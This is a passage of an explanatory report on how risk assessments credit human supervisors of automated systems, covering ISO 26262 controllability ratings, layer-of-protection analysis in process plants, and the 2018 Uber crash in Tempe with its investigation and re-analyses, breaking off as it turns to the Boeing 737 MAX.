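# Overestimated human supervisors and underestimated hazards in the risk assessment of autonomous systems

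## How a risk assessment counts a human supervisor as a safeguard

Many automated systems go into service with a human supervisor who must take over when the automation fails. In March 2018, a test car that Uber was running in automated mode struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a test driver at the wheel as its supervisor. Citing the federal investigation, Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2021) report in *Proceedings of the 2nd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* that the car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

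The supervisor of an automated system is the person who watches it and has to step in when necessary, such as a test driver, a car owner, a pilot or a remote operator. When a company or regulator decides whether the system is safe enough, its risk assessment normally counts the supervisor as one of the safeguards against injury. A long-standing criticism is that these assessments overestimate how well the supervisor will perform and underestimate the hazards of the automation. After an accident, people can make a related error by attributing too much of the cause to the supervisor's lapse. Judging the criticism requires knowing how an assessment quantifies the supervisor's contribution to safety.

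### From hazard to tolerable risk

A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm, such as an automated car failing to recognise a pedestrian. An analyst lists a system's hazards, estimates how likely each one is and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with a criterion for tolerable risk. According to *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020), standards for road vehicles and medical devices both follow this outline.

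For supervised systems a good deal hangs on a step in between. Something or somebody usually stands between the hazard and the harm, and the analyst lowers the estimated risk to allow for it. Anything that should stop a hazard from causing harm, technical or human, is a safeguard, and the reduction in risk that the analyst grants for it is its credit. A supervisor's credit depends on the miss probability: the chance that the supervisor fails to act correctly and in time on a demand, which is a moment when harm will follow unless they act. In the simplest case

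frequency of harm = frequency of demands × miss probability.

In a hypothetical example, an automated car would crash once every 10,000 miles if nobody intervened. A supervisor who fails to prevent one in a hundred of those crashes reduces the rate to one per million miles. If the supervisor fails one time in five, the car crashes every 50,000 miles. While it takes engineering to make the car need intervention less often, an assessor may be able to lower the assumed failure rate just by judging the supervisor more favorably, and the calculation cannot test that judgment.

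### The driver's credit in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, meaning protection against malfunctions in their electrical and electronic systems. Analysts who follow it rate every hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and rates how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction would matter. The third scale, controllability, accounts for the driver. FAME's taxonomy entry *Controllability* (2025) quotes the standard's 2018 edition, which defines it as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved". Those persons include passengers and bystanders, so a pedestrian's ability to jump clear also counts in the car's favor.

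Controllability has four classes, and an annex to the standard gives percentages as a guide. For C2, at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid the harm, as quoted in Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. The threshold for C1 is 99%, and C3 covers everything below 90%. The last column of the table gives the outcome for a hazard with the highest severity (S3) and the highest exposure (E4).

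| Class | Meaning | Drivers who can avoid the harm | Implied miss probability | Required integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all | Negligible | None |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | 1% or less | ASIL B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% | 1% to 10% | ASIL C |
| C3 | Difficult or impossible to control | Under 90% | Over 10% | ASIL D |

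An Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) determines how much the manufacturer must do to prevent or contain the malfunction. The levels run from A to D, and below A is a grade for which ordinary quality management is enough. In effect, the sum of the three ratings sets the level. D requires the highest possible sum (3 + 4 + 3 = 10), as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains, and in the standard's lookup table each point below 10 lowers the level by one letter.

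A failure that can kill and can occur in everyday driving is rated C3 if the analyst thinks that many drivers could not cope with it, and the manufacturer must then meet ASIL D. If the analyst thinks that 99 drivers in 100 would cope, the rating is C1 and the manufacturer need only meet ASIL B. To lower the requirement as much through the exposure scale, the analyst would have to rate the probability of the dangerous situation as low (E2) instead of high (E4). By lowering the ASIL, crediting the driver also permits less rigorous engineering of the parts whose failure the driver is supposed to catch.

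The engineering society SAE International distinguishes six levels of driving automation by how much they leave to the driver. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, and at Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system, the kind of driver assistance now common in new cars, handles both, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3 the system drives itself in some conditions, and the driver may look away as long as they can take over on request. Level 4 systems need no human within the conditions they were built for, and Level 5 systems would need no human in any conditions.

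Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) assessed a generic system that steers continuously to keep a car in its lane, following the ISO 26262 procedure at each of these levels. Their report for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, identifies five hazards, including the system steering too little to hold the lane and switching off without warning, and considers 48 driving situations.

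By definition, a Level 2 driver is ready to take over at once, but human factors research and several reports of misuse suggested that real drivers often are not. The analysts therefore rated Level 2 twice, with an engaged driver and with a disengaged one, and treated disengagement as misuse that a manufacturer can foresee. Four of the five hazards rose from ASIL B with the engaged driver to ASIL D with the disengaged one, matching their ratings at Levels 3, 4 and 5. The fifth, in which the system actively steers the car out of its lane, was rated D throughout. Only C3 can produce a D, so the analysts evidently did not trust even an attentive driver to catch that hazard. For the other four, the car and the malfunction were the same in both ratings, and only the analysts' assumption about the driver changed.

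An assumption with that much influence should rest on measurement, and sometimes it does. But the rating is based on an average driver in suitable condition with ordinary training, and according to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), it may in practice come from the judgement of experienced testers, accompanied by statistical data. There is also some evidence on whether different experts arrive at the same rating.

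When there is no driver to credit with controlling a hazard, the controllability rating needs another basis. Brewer and colleagues assigned C3 to Levels 4 and 5. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating the car's own fallback, such as its ability to pull over safely within the time that the fault allows. The paper gives separate ratings to the capability that designers claim from the architecture and the capability that tests support in a given scene, where the shoulder may be blocked or the sun low. It accepts a success rate as evidence only if the conditions, the definition of failure and the sample size are also reported. The same rule would be sensible for human safeguards, and the C1 rating of an "average driver in suitable condition" would often fail it.

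ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. A car that fails to recognise a pedestrian while its sensors and computers all work as designed has not malfunctioned in this sense. An analyst who applied only ISO 26262 could therefore follow every step correctly and still leave out this kind of hazard, which is the most typical of automated driving. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from functions that work as intended but not well enough. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) adds that ISO 26262 contains no explicit requirement to work out the net risk of the whole system.

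### The operator's credit in a process plant

Chemical plants and refineries have supervised automation for much longer than carmakers have, and their engineers include the human more openly in the risk calculation. They usually use layer-of-protection analysis, or LOPA. The analyst estimates how often an initiating event, such as a failed control loop, happens, then multiplies that frequency by the probability that each independent protection layer fails when needed. For an operator who answers an alarm, the analyst usually assumes one failure in ten, a probability of 0.1, which *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* calls one LOPA credit.

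In an example with invented numbers, a reactor's cooling fails once every ten years. The probability that the operator fails to shut the reactor down after the alarm is 0.1, and the probability that a relief valve then fails to open is 0.01. A release therefore occurs with a frequency of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year, or once in 10,000 years. If the company tolerates at most one release in 10,000 years, the plant passes. Without credit for the operator, the calculated frequency is once in 1,000 years, and the company has to buy another layer of protection, such as an automatic shutdown.

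Process Improvement Institute (2011), a consultancy, credits a layer of protection only if it is independent of the initiating event and the other layers, can stop the accident, is kept in working order, and is proven to achieve the probability assigned to it. Guidance from Purdue University sets more specific conditions for human operators. The operator must be responding to an actual alarm, not just a reading on a screen, someone must be at the alarm panel continuously, procedures and training must exist, and about 20 minutes must remain before the situation becomes dangerous. The analyst may credit the operator only once, however many things the operator could try.

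Engineers disagree about whether even this much is safe to assume. Some companies give humans no credit because error rates at a particular site are hard to estimate and measure. Process Improvement Institute (2026) argues against this reluctance because instruments also fail, and an operator can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, treats crediting operators as fairly common and asks whether plants do enough to achieve the assumed 90%. The alarm itself must also work. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* points to nuisance alarms and to alarm floods, in which so many alarms go off together that operators may miss the one that matters.

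A trained operator with 20 minutes and a written procedure is credited with a 90% success rate, while a motorist whom an analyst places in C1 is credited with 99%, often with only a second or two to react. The figures are not fully comparable, because the operator's failure probability also covers the alarm hardware, and many C1 events are mild disturbances that drivers correct by reflex with their hands already on the wheel. Those reflexes help justify the higher figure for a person who is driving, but much less so for someone who has spent the last hour watching a computer drive.

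### Who the supervisors are

The plainest difference between supervisors is how much time they have to act. Thieme and colleagues observe that a driver may have one second to avoid a collision, while the operator of an autonomous ship would typically have much longer. In research they cite, drivers needed between 2 and 26 seconds to take back control from automation in non-urgent handovers. In the time available, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out. An assessment that allows time only for carrying out the response will be too optimistic.

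Training varies just as widely. Drivers need only an ordinary licence to supervise Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or General Motors' Super Cruise, both Level 2 systems. Test drivers for companies developing automated driving systems are paid and trained to supervise them, but they too must react quickly after long uneventful periods. Airline pilots fly in pairs and regularly practise handling failures in simulators. They may have minutes to respond at cruising altitude but only seconds near the ground. On London's Victoria line, a computer drives the train between stations, while a trained operator in the cab starts it and can stop it.

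A supervisor may also lack the information needed to intervene. A driver who has not steered for a while may be unaware that the car has been compensating for a slippery road or a pull to one side, as Brewer and colleagues point out, and after a failure may not understand which functions are still running. A remote operator has even less information, because they cannot feel the vehicle move and depend on what the sensors and data link deliver. In some systems, remote staff hardly supervise at all. Waymo's driverless taxis can request guidance from people in an operations centre, but the car does the driving and has to deal with an imminent collision by itself. An analyst could credit those staff with freeing a stranded car, but not with preventing such a collision.

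Levels of automation, which describe how the work is divided, capture these differences poorly. Thieme and colleagues warn that a smaller role for the human is not necessarily an easier one, because taking over a complex system after a long spell of monitoring can be harder than running it all along. They describe an alternative scheme from shipping that classifies systems by how long the operator can safely be away and whether the automation can calculate in advance how long it can operate alone. This is more useful to a risk analyst, who can at least tell from it when the operator could be needed and how much notice there will be.

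### Two errors before an accident and one after it

An analyst overestimates the supervisor by assuming a lower miss probability than the evidence warrants. For example, an analyst who rates a lane-centring failure C1 because they assume the driver is attentive makes this error if drivers of such cars are often inattentive. One known reason they might be is automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely once it has seemed reliable.

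An assessment underestimates a hazard when it omits the hazard or assumes that it is rarer or milder than the evidence warrants. This error concerns the automation and its surroundings, so an assessment can contain it even when it rates the supervisor correctly. If the assessment also overrates the supervisor, the two errors multiply. An analyst who assumes that demands on the supervisor and the supervisor's misses are each ten times rarer than they are understates the risk by a factor of a hundred.

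Over-attribution to the supervisor happens after an accident, when investigators, courts, companies or the public give the supervisor's error more causal weight than the evidence warrants. The supervisor may well have done something wrong, but other causes, such as a missing alarm, a known software weakness or a decision to rely on one tired person, then receive too little weight.

Overestimating how reliably supervisors catch failures can lead the same industry both to trust them too much and to blame them too much. A designer who assumes that a supervisor will catch 99 failures in 100 leaves out a second safeguard. When a supervisor misses one, an analyst who shares the assumption sees a rare lapse by an unusually careless person. If both had believed that supervisors miss one failure in three, the designer would have added the safeguard, and the analyst would have seen the miss as something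 the system was bound to produce eventually.

All three definitions depend on what the evidence warrants, so an assessment can also err in the opposite direction. A company that gives a capable operator no credit underestimates the supervisor, and people who study only accidents miss the failures that a supervisor corrected.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the criticism. Accident investigations show in detail how a safeguard failed, but not how often it works. Calculations show how much a wrong miss probability would matter, but not whether anyone assumes one. Experiments on judgement can show whether people misjudge risks of this type. Tests of risk assessments can show whether trained analysts using formal methods do any better. Experiments on supervision measure misses directly, though mostly in simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Data from systems in service come from real roads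 and flights, but successful interventions often go unrecorded. Trials of remedies show whether better monitoring, alarms or assessment methods change the outcome, which indirectly tests whether the criticism is right.

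## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: the investigation and three re-analyses

The Tempe crash has one of the most detailed public records of any failure of a supervised automated system. The main source is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its investigators had the car's sensor logs, video of the test driver and a good deal of information from Uber about how it ran its tests, so they could establish what the software and the driver did and what the company had expected of each.

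### The last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 was driving itself north along Mill Avenue at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was developing the automated driving system, had put one test driver in the car. Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

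The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. To predict where an object would go, the software first classified it as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then combined the usual goal of that class, such as following a lane, with the object's recent positions. It assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. Herzberg's classification kept changing, so the software repeatedly discarded the positions that showed she was walking towards the car's lane.

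| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car and driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Driver has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Car comes out of a curve |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
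| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software registers an emergency and withholds braking |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Driver looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds, gentle slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Driver turns the wheel |

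The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later. The software had never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even a correct classification might not have been enough to predict the crossing, because Uber had not designed the software to assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian.

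Uber had deliberately programmed the car to delay and limit its braking in an emergency. The software registered an emergency when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a deceleration that changed faster than 5 m/s³. It then held off braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the driver could take over. If the hazard remained, the car braked to its permitted maximum only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gently. Uber told investigators that it wanted to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres.

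The software did not alert the driver when the suppression began, so for one of the 1.2 seconds in which it was predicting a collision, the only safeguard left was a driver who did not know about it. Under the Purdue guidance for process plants, the driver would have received no credit as a safeguard.

### What an attentive driver could have done

Investigators who visited the crash site at the same hour on later nights found visibility considerably better than in the car's video. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. In the video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable.

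The NTSB was more cautious about how soon a driver would have noticed Herzberg. Drivers in a curve seldom look beyond their own lane, so the NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might not have seen her until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before the impact. Full braking would have stopped the car from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds. The investigators therefore estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and begin to respond.

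If anything, the estimate seems slightly low. The investigators appear to have subtracted the braking time from the time remaining, but a car that brakes steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered at full speed in the same time. The Uber needed about 70 feet to stop, so a driver could have started braking most of a second later and still have stopped short of Herzberg. When the driver looked up, the car was only about 60 feet from her, too close to stop in time.

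An attentive driver would therefore quite likely have saved Herzberg's life. How much credit a test driver deserves in a risk assessment also depends on how often test drivers are attentive, and the investigation measured this for one driver on one trip. In the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her personal phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue one lap before the crash. In roughly the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. According to the streaming provider's records, her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had registered no input.

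If a hazard had appeared at a random moment of that trip, there was about one chance in three that she would have been looking down. Her probability of missing it may be somewhat higher or lower, because a driver who is watching the road can still miss something and a short glance down may leave enough time to react. Even so, the 1% miss probability that ISO 26262 implies for its "simply controllable" class is very hard to believe for her that night.

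### What Uber had assumed

According to the NTSB, Uber's strategy relied on the assumption that an attentive driver would recognise a hazard and take control in time. To prepare new drivers for this, the company trained them for at least three weeks, partly on a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians, and told them to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. But it made little effort to check whether they did this once they were alone in the car.

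Every car had a camera that faced the driver, so the company could have measured attention directly. Managers checked the video infrequently, usually after somebody had reported a possible violation, and kept a record only if they found one. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken the ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. These cases should have made the company doubt its assumption, though nobody could have calculated a rate from them without knowing how many checks had found no violation. Even a small random sample of the video would have been more useful for assessing the risk.

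The driver in the crash had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, had no disciplinary record and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at her video before the crash.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber sent out two people in each car. One sat at the wheel while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. After a new tablet made it easier to take notes, Uber gave both jobs to the person at the wheel, which allowed it to run more cars. That person then had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague in the next seat who could spot a hazard or object to phone use.

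Uber also did without the Volvo XC90's built-in emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, but a test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, makes its figures more believable. Thatcham staged the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

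In most of Volvo's simulations, the car only had to slow down enough for Herzberg to walk clear. Police calculated that she had needed another 2.1 feet.

Uber already knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. The trainers prepared drivers for them, but the engineers had left them out of the software's assumptions about pedestrians. The company in effect relied on the driver to handle jaywalkers, so it underestimated the hazard they posed because it overestimated the driver as a supervisor.

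Uber had no formal risk assessment in which someone could have caught this. Its self-driving division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was also responsible for safety, but had no background in safety management. Because Uber relied heavily on its driver without working out how much risk that removed, we can learn less from the crash about risk assessment at companies that do make the calculation.

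### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test there a week later. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it had changed how it dealt with both the hazard and the supervisor.

The new software could predict a pedestrian crossing anywhere, and it kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed. Uber removed action suppression, raised the limit on abrupt braking from 5 to 20 m/s³ and allowed the car to brake hard even when this would only make a collision less severe. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The conflict between the two systems had been Uber's reason for disabling that safeguard, and its engineers resolved it within nine months by moving their own radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system should have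 priority.

Uber also went back to having two people in each car. The person at the wheel now had only to watch the road, did so for at most four hours per shift, and had to take a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime when that person looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to their manager. The company set up a separate safety department under an experienced safety manager and began to build a formal safety management system, which it expected to take four to five years. Any employee could ask for testing to stop.

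The evidence that these changes worked is weak. Uber ran a simulation in which its new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time, but its engineers had revised that software with this crash in mind. The company also reported no increase in false alarms after it abolished action suppression. By then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so the result may not hold at the 45 mph it had allowed in Tempe. The NTSB wrote only that the changes in staffing and monitoring "begin" to address the failures of oversight.

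### Probable cause and the prosecution

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It named three failings by Uber as contributing factors: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. After these, it listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

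This order fits poorly with the report's earlier analysis, which describes long visual distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. The report also reviews research on people who monitor automation and concludes that "humans are very poor at this task". If so, a company that puts one person in a car for hours to watch a computer drive should expect that person to stop watching, and Uber's decision to depend on the operator explains more of the crash than her lapse does.

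In the NTSB's defence, the driver did more than let her mind wander. She put her phone in the console about 15 minutes before she set off, and the streaming began before the car reached a public road. Boredom on that trip can't have caused it, although she may have learned from months of uneventful laps that she could get away with it. She also broke a rule that Uber enforced with dismissal. But Uber had caught 18 other drivers breaking its phone rules, so it could have foreseen her behaviour, whether one calls it complacency or misconduct.

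A simple test of causation doesn't support the ranking either. An attentive driver would probably have prevented the death, and so would a braking system that Uber had switched off, according to Volvo's simulation and Thatcham's test. The NTSB may simply have put the event closest to the crash first. Its mandate excludes assigning fault, and most of its 19 findings concern Uber, while only two concern the driver's inattention. It addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations. The probable-cause statement, which is the part most people will read, therefore looks like a mild case of over-attribution to the supervisor in a report that otherwise avoids it.

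The police reconstruction had a narrower purpose. As Green explains in *Death By Uber Part 2*, it was meant to determine whether the collision was avoidable, because prosecutors can charge a person only over an avoidable one. If an attentive driver could have stopped in time, the inattentive driver can be charged, regardless of whether her employer could reasonably have expected her to stay attentive.

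In March 2019, the county attorney reviewing the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She was the only party a criminal court held responsible for the crash. Even if the court was right about her, the case shows how a process that examines one person's conduct can leave out most of the causes the investigators listed.

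### Wider explanations of the crash

Several researchers have since used the crash to study causes other than the driver. In *Models and methods for collision analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2019) applied eight accident analysis methods to the crash to find one suitable for a planned road collision investigation branch in Britain. They compared the methods on systemic, theoretical, methodological and practical criteria. They recommended AcciMap, a diagram that arranges the decisions and events behind an accident by level, from government and regulators at the top to the road at the bottom, and shows the causal links between them. A companion diagram, the Actor Map, shows who could influence events at each level.

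Stanton and Salmon's *Actor Map and AcciMap* shifts the focus from the driver and pedestrian to broader influences that it identifies as necessary for the collision. One was the lack of national and international standards for designing and testing automation, which left Uber without technical guidance on interfaces or test procedures.

The comparison is more informative about the methods than about the crash. The RAC Foundation's *Models and methods for collision analysis*, a companion report on the same eight methods, came out in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report. Its comparison relies on expert judgment. The choice of method also affects the result, because an analyst whose diagram has a row for regulators will look for something to put in it. The AcciMap can show that a regulator's inaction belongs in the explanation, but it does not measure how much difference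 the inaction made.

In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) analysed 48 public documents: 18 from the federal investigation (including the final report), seven from Uber and 23 press reports, some of which quoted internal emails. He labelled every relevant passage, merged the labels into broader concepts and compared these with existing theories of accidents. From this he developed a framework of 24 patterns of failure in five groups, which he calls structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural.

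Two of Macrae's patterns describe an overestimated supervisor. "Vigilance dependencies" are functions that work only if a person pays attention from moment to moment. "Presumptive reliability" is the belief that people can keep this up for long periods with little support. Macrae argues that the two reinforced each other at Uber. Managers took the driver's vigilance for granted, so they could build a test programme that depended on it, and the company had too little safety expertise for anyone to challenge the belief. He also describes an "insensitivity to experience" with hazards. Drivers kept meeting jaywalkers, but this apparently did not lead the company to improve the software.

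According to press reports in Macrae's collection, Uber's managers wanted to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018 and paid close attention to the number of miles driven. This focus reportedly influenced the decision to put one person in each car. In November 2017, managers introduced a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride. Within days, engineers reportedly removed the car's ability to brake in an emergency. Shortly before the crash, one manager recommended that the company not drive the cars more than necessary.

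Some of this reporting is hard to reconcile with the official record. Uber's records listed 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle struck the Uber car. According to a press report, cars were damaged almost every other day in the month before the crash. The two figures may measure different things, and Macrae himself notes that some of the reporting is contested.

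In the three weeks before the crash, the cars reportedly needed a human intervention every one to three miles. That doesn't fit easily with the usual explanation of complacency, which is that people stop paying close attention to automation that rarely fails. But an average over a whole fleet may not describe a familiar route. On the night of the crash, the software had been driving for 19 minutes without a takeover, most of a lap of the 11-mile circuit. If the reported average is even roughly right, test drivers had been correcting the software many times a day, and their successes could have made relying on them look safer than it was.

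Macrae calls his framework provisional because it is based on a single case, and he leaves testing it on other cases to later research. His method also can't show which of the 24 patterns make a fatal crash more likely and which are common in any company that develops a new technology quickly. That would require a comparison between companies, since other developers may have had the same ambitious deadlines and the same faith in their test drivers without killing anyone.

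### Appicharla's hypothesis about trains

Appicharla (2025), in *From Nobel Prize(s) to Safety Risk Management*, extends the argument to railways. Appicharla, a systems engineer, uses a method developed in 2005 at Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board that combines three established tools. The Swiss cheese model holds that accidents happen when holes in successive layers of defence line up. The Management Oversight and Risk Tree is a long checklist, in the form of a fault tree, for finding inadequate controls and the management failures behind them. A framework by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen connects the levels of an organisation, from the regulator to the front line. Appicharla adds the biases in judgment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described.

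He applies this framework to the NTSB report and draws nine lessons. The first is that the designers foresaw that the software would be inadequate at detecting and responding to objects, and relied on the driver to compensate. Other lessons concern the lack of standards, the limits of common hazard-analysis techniques and the false sense of security that builds up over a long period without incident. He also draws on his earlier paper about the Boeing 737 MAX to describe a gradual drift towards danger under commercial pressure.

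Appicharla also fairly criticizes the official investigation, although he concedes he is arguing with hindsight. The investigators did not establish why the classification kept changing, or whether the software's training data had lacked suitable examples. They documented the driver's gaze to a tenth of a second but gave no comparable account of the neural network's errors. Examining the human more closely than the machine can easily lead investigators to report more about the human's mistakes.

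From all this he derives the hypothesis that the autonomous train industry underestimates significant hazards, such as a collision, and makes a second error, which he words as "over-estimation of failure of human safety supervisor". This wording is easy to misread. Someone who overestimates the supervisor expects too few failures, but overestimating the supervisor's *failure* means giving that failure too much weight. In a risk assessment, it could even mean assuming that supervisors fail more often than they do, which would make the assessment too cautious.

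His second lesson makes his meaning fairly clear, because there he uses nearly the same phrase and blames the problem on an oversimplified view of causes and a tendency to look for confirmation that the human was at fault. Read literally, then, his hypothesis is about over-attribution to the supervisor. Yet his first lesson describes designers who expected too much of a supervisor before the accident. The two claims are compatible, and the Uber crash may well illustrate both, but they need different evidence. A test for overestimation would compare the miss probability that an assessment assumes with the rate at which supervisors actually miss hazards. A test for over-attribution would compare the causes that investigators or courts emphasise with the causes that the evidence supports.

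Appicharla reads documents from the rail sector and notes what they leave out. The European research project ASTRail analysed the hazards of moving-block signalling, which continuously adjusts the safe distance between trains, but he thinks it did not properly define the system or consider human and organisational factors. Guidance from the Rail Safety and Standards Board requires analysts to define the system, but he objects that it does not cover gradual drift or biases in judgment. He also cites the European Union Agency for Railways, which admits that each technical discipline in the sector has its own approach to common issues, including acceptable levels of risk.

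These may be real weaknesses, but they don't show that either error occurred. An assessor could follow guidance that never mentions bias and still assign a realistic miss probability. Appicharla's material also doesn't support his conclusion that the conditions behind the Uber crash are present in the rail sector. He treats differences in terminology between rail and AI documents as proof that the sector lacks conceptual clarity, and he attributes particular biases to Uber's designers without evidence of how they reached their decisions.

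The two settings also differ in practice. A train runs on its own track, usually under signals that keep it apart from other trains, and may need hundreds of metres to stop. A supervisor in the cab often couldn't prevent a collision with a person on the line even by reacting at once, so an assessment may rely on the supervisor less for preventing such collisions and more for other tasks, such as checking the doors.

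Appicharla's proposal is a qualitative hypothesis based on one car crash and a reading of rail documents. He presents no accident involving an autonomous train and does not show that any rail assessment used a wrong miss probability. The three re-analyses are not three independent confirmations that Uber expected too much of its driver, because they all interpret the same crash, and Macrae and Appicharla both rely heavily on the NTSB's findings.

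## Other accident investigations: the Boeing 737 MAX, partly automated cars and automatic trains

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes offer some evidence on whether trained analysts working to a standard also expect too much of supervisors. The Tempe crash offers none, because Uber had no formal risk assessment. Boeing formally assessed the type of failure that later brought down both aircraft, followed the regulator's guidance on what to expect of pilots, and had pilots try out the failure in a simulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, approved the result. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 on board.

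### What MCAS did

The MAX is based on an older model, the 737 NG, but has larger engines. During design, Boeing found that the new engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface on the tail. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and started when a sensor reported an angle of attack above a threshold.

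Pilots can use a pair of thumb switches to trim a 737, which means adjusting the stabiliser until they no longer have to push or pull on the control column. Using the switches also stopped or reversed MCAS. But if the sensor's angle reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later, and the original design set no limit on how often this could happen. A sensor stuck at a false high reading could therefore make MCAS repeatedly push the nose down in an aircraft that was nowhere near a stall.

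According to the Indonesian accident report, as quoted by AirInsight, MCAS could command at most 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement. The system moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full activation took about nine seconds, which fits the nine- and ten-second movements on the flight recorders.

*Models of Human-Automation Systems*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, describes a further change from the NG. On the NG, pulling back on the column stopped the motor if it was trimming the nose down. Boeing disabled this cut-off for MCAS, which was supposed to work while the pilot was pulling back. The cockpit did not show which system was moving the stabiliser, so pilots could not tell whether pulling back would stop it. The researchers found the problem by drawing each design as a diagram of states and transitions and comparing the two. They assumed that an experienced 737 pilot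 would expect the MAX to behave like the NG. They did this years after the crashes and knew where to look, but the comparison used only information that Boeing had at the time.

### How Boeing rated an MCAS failure

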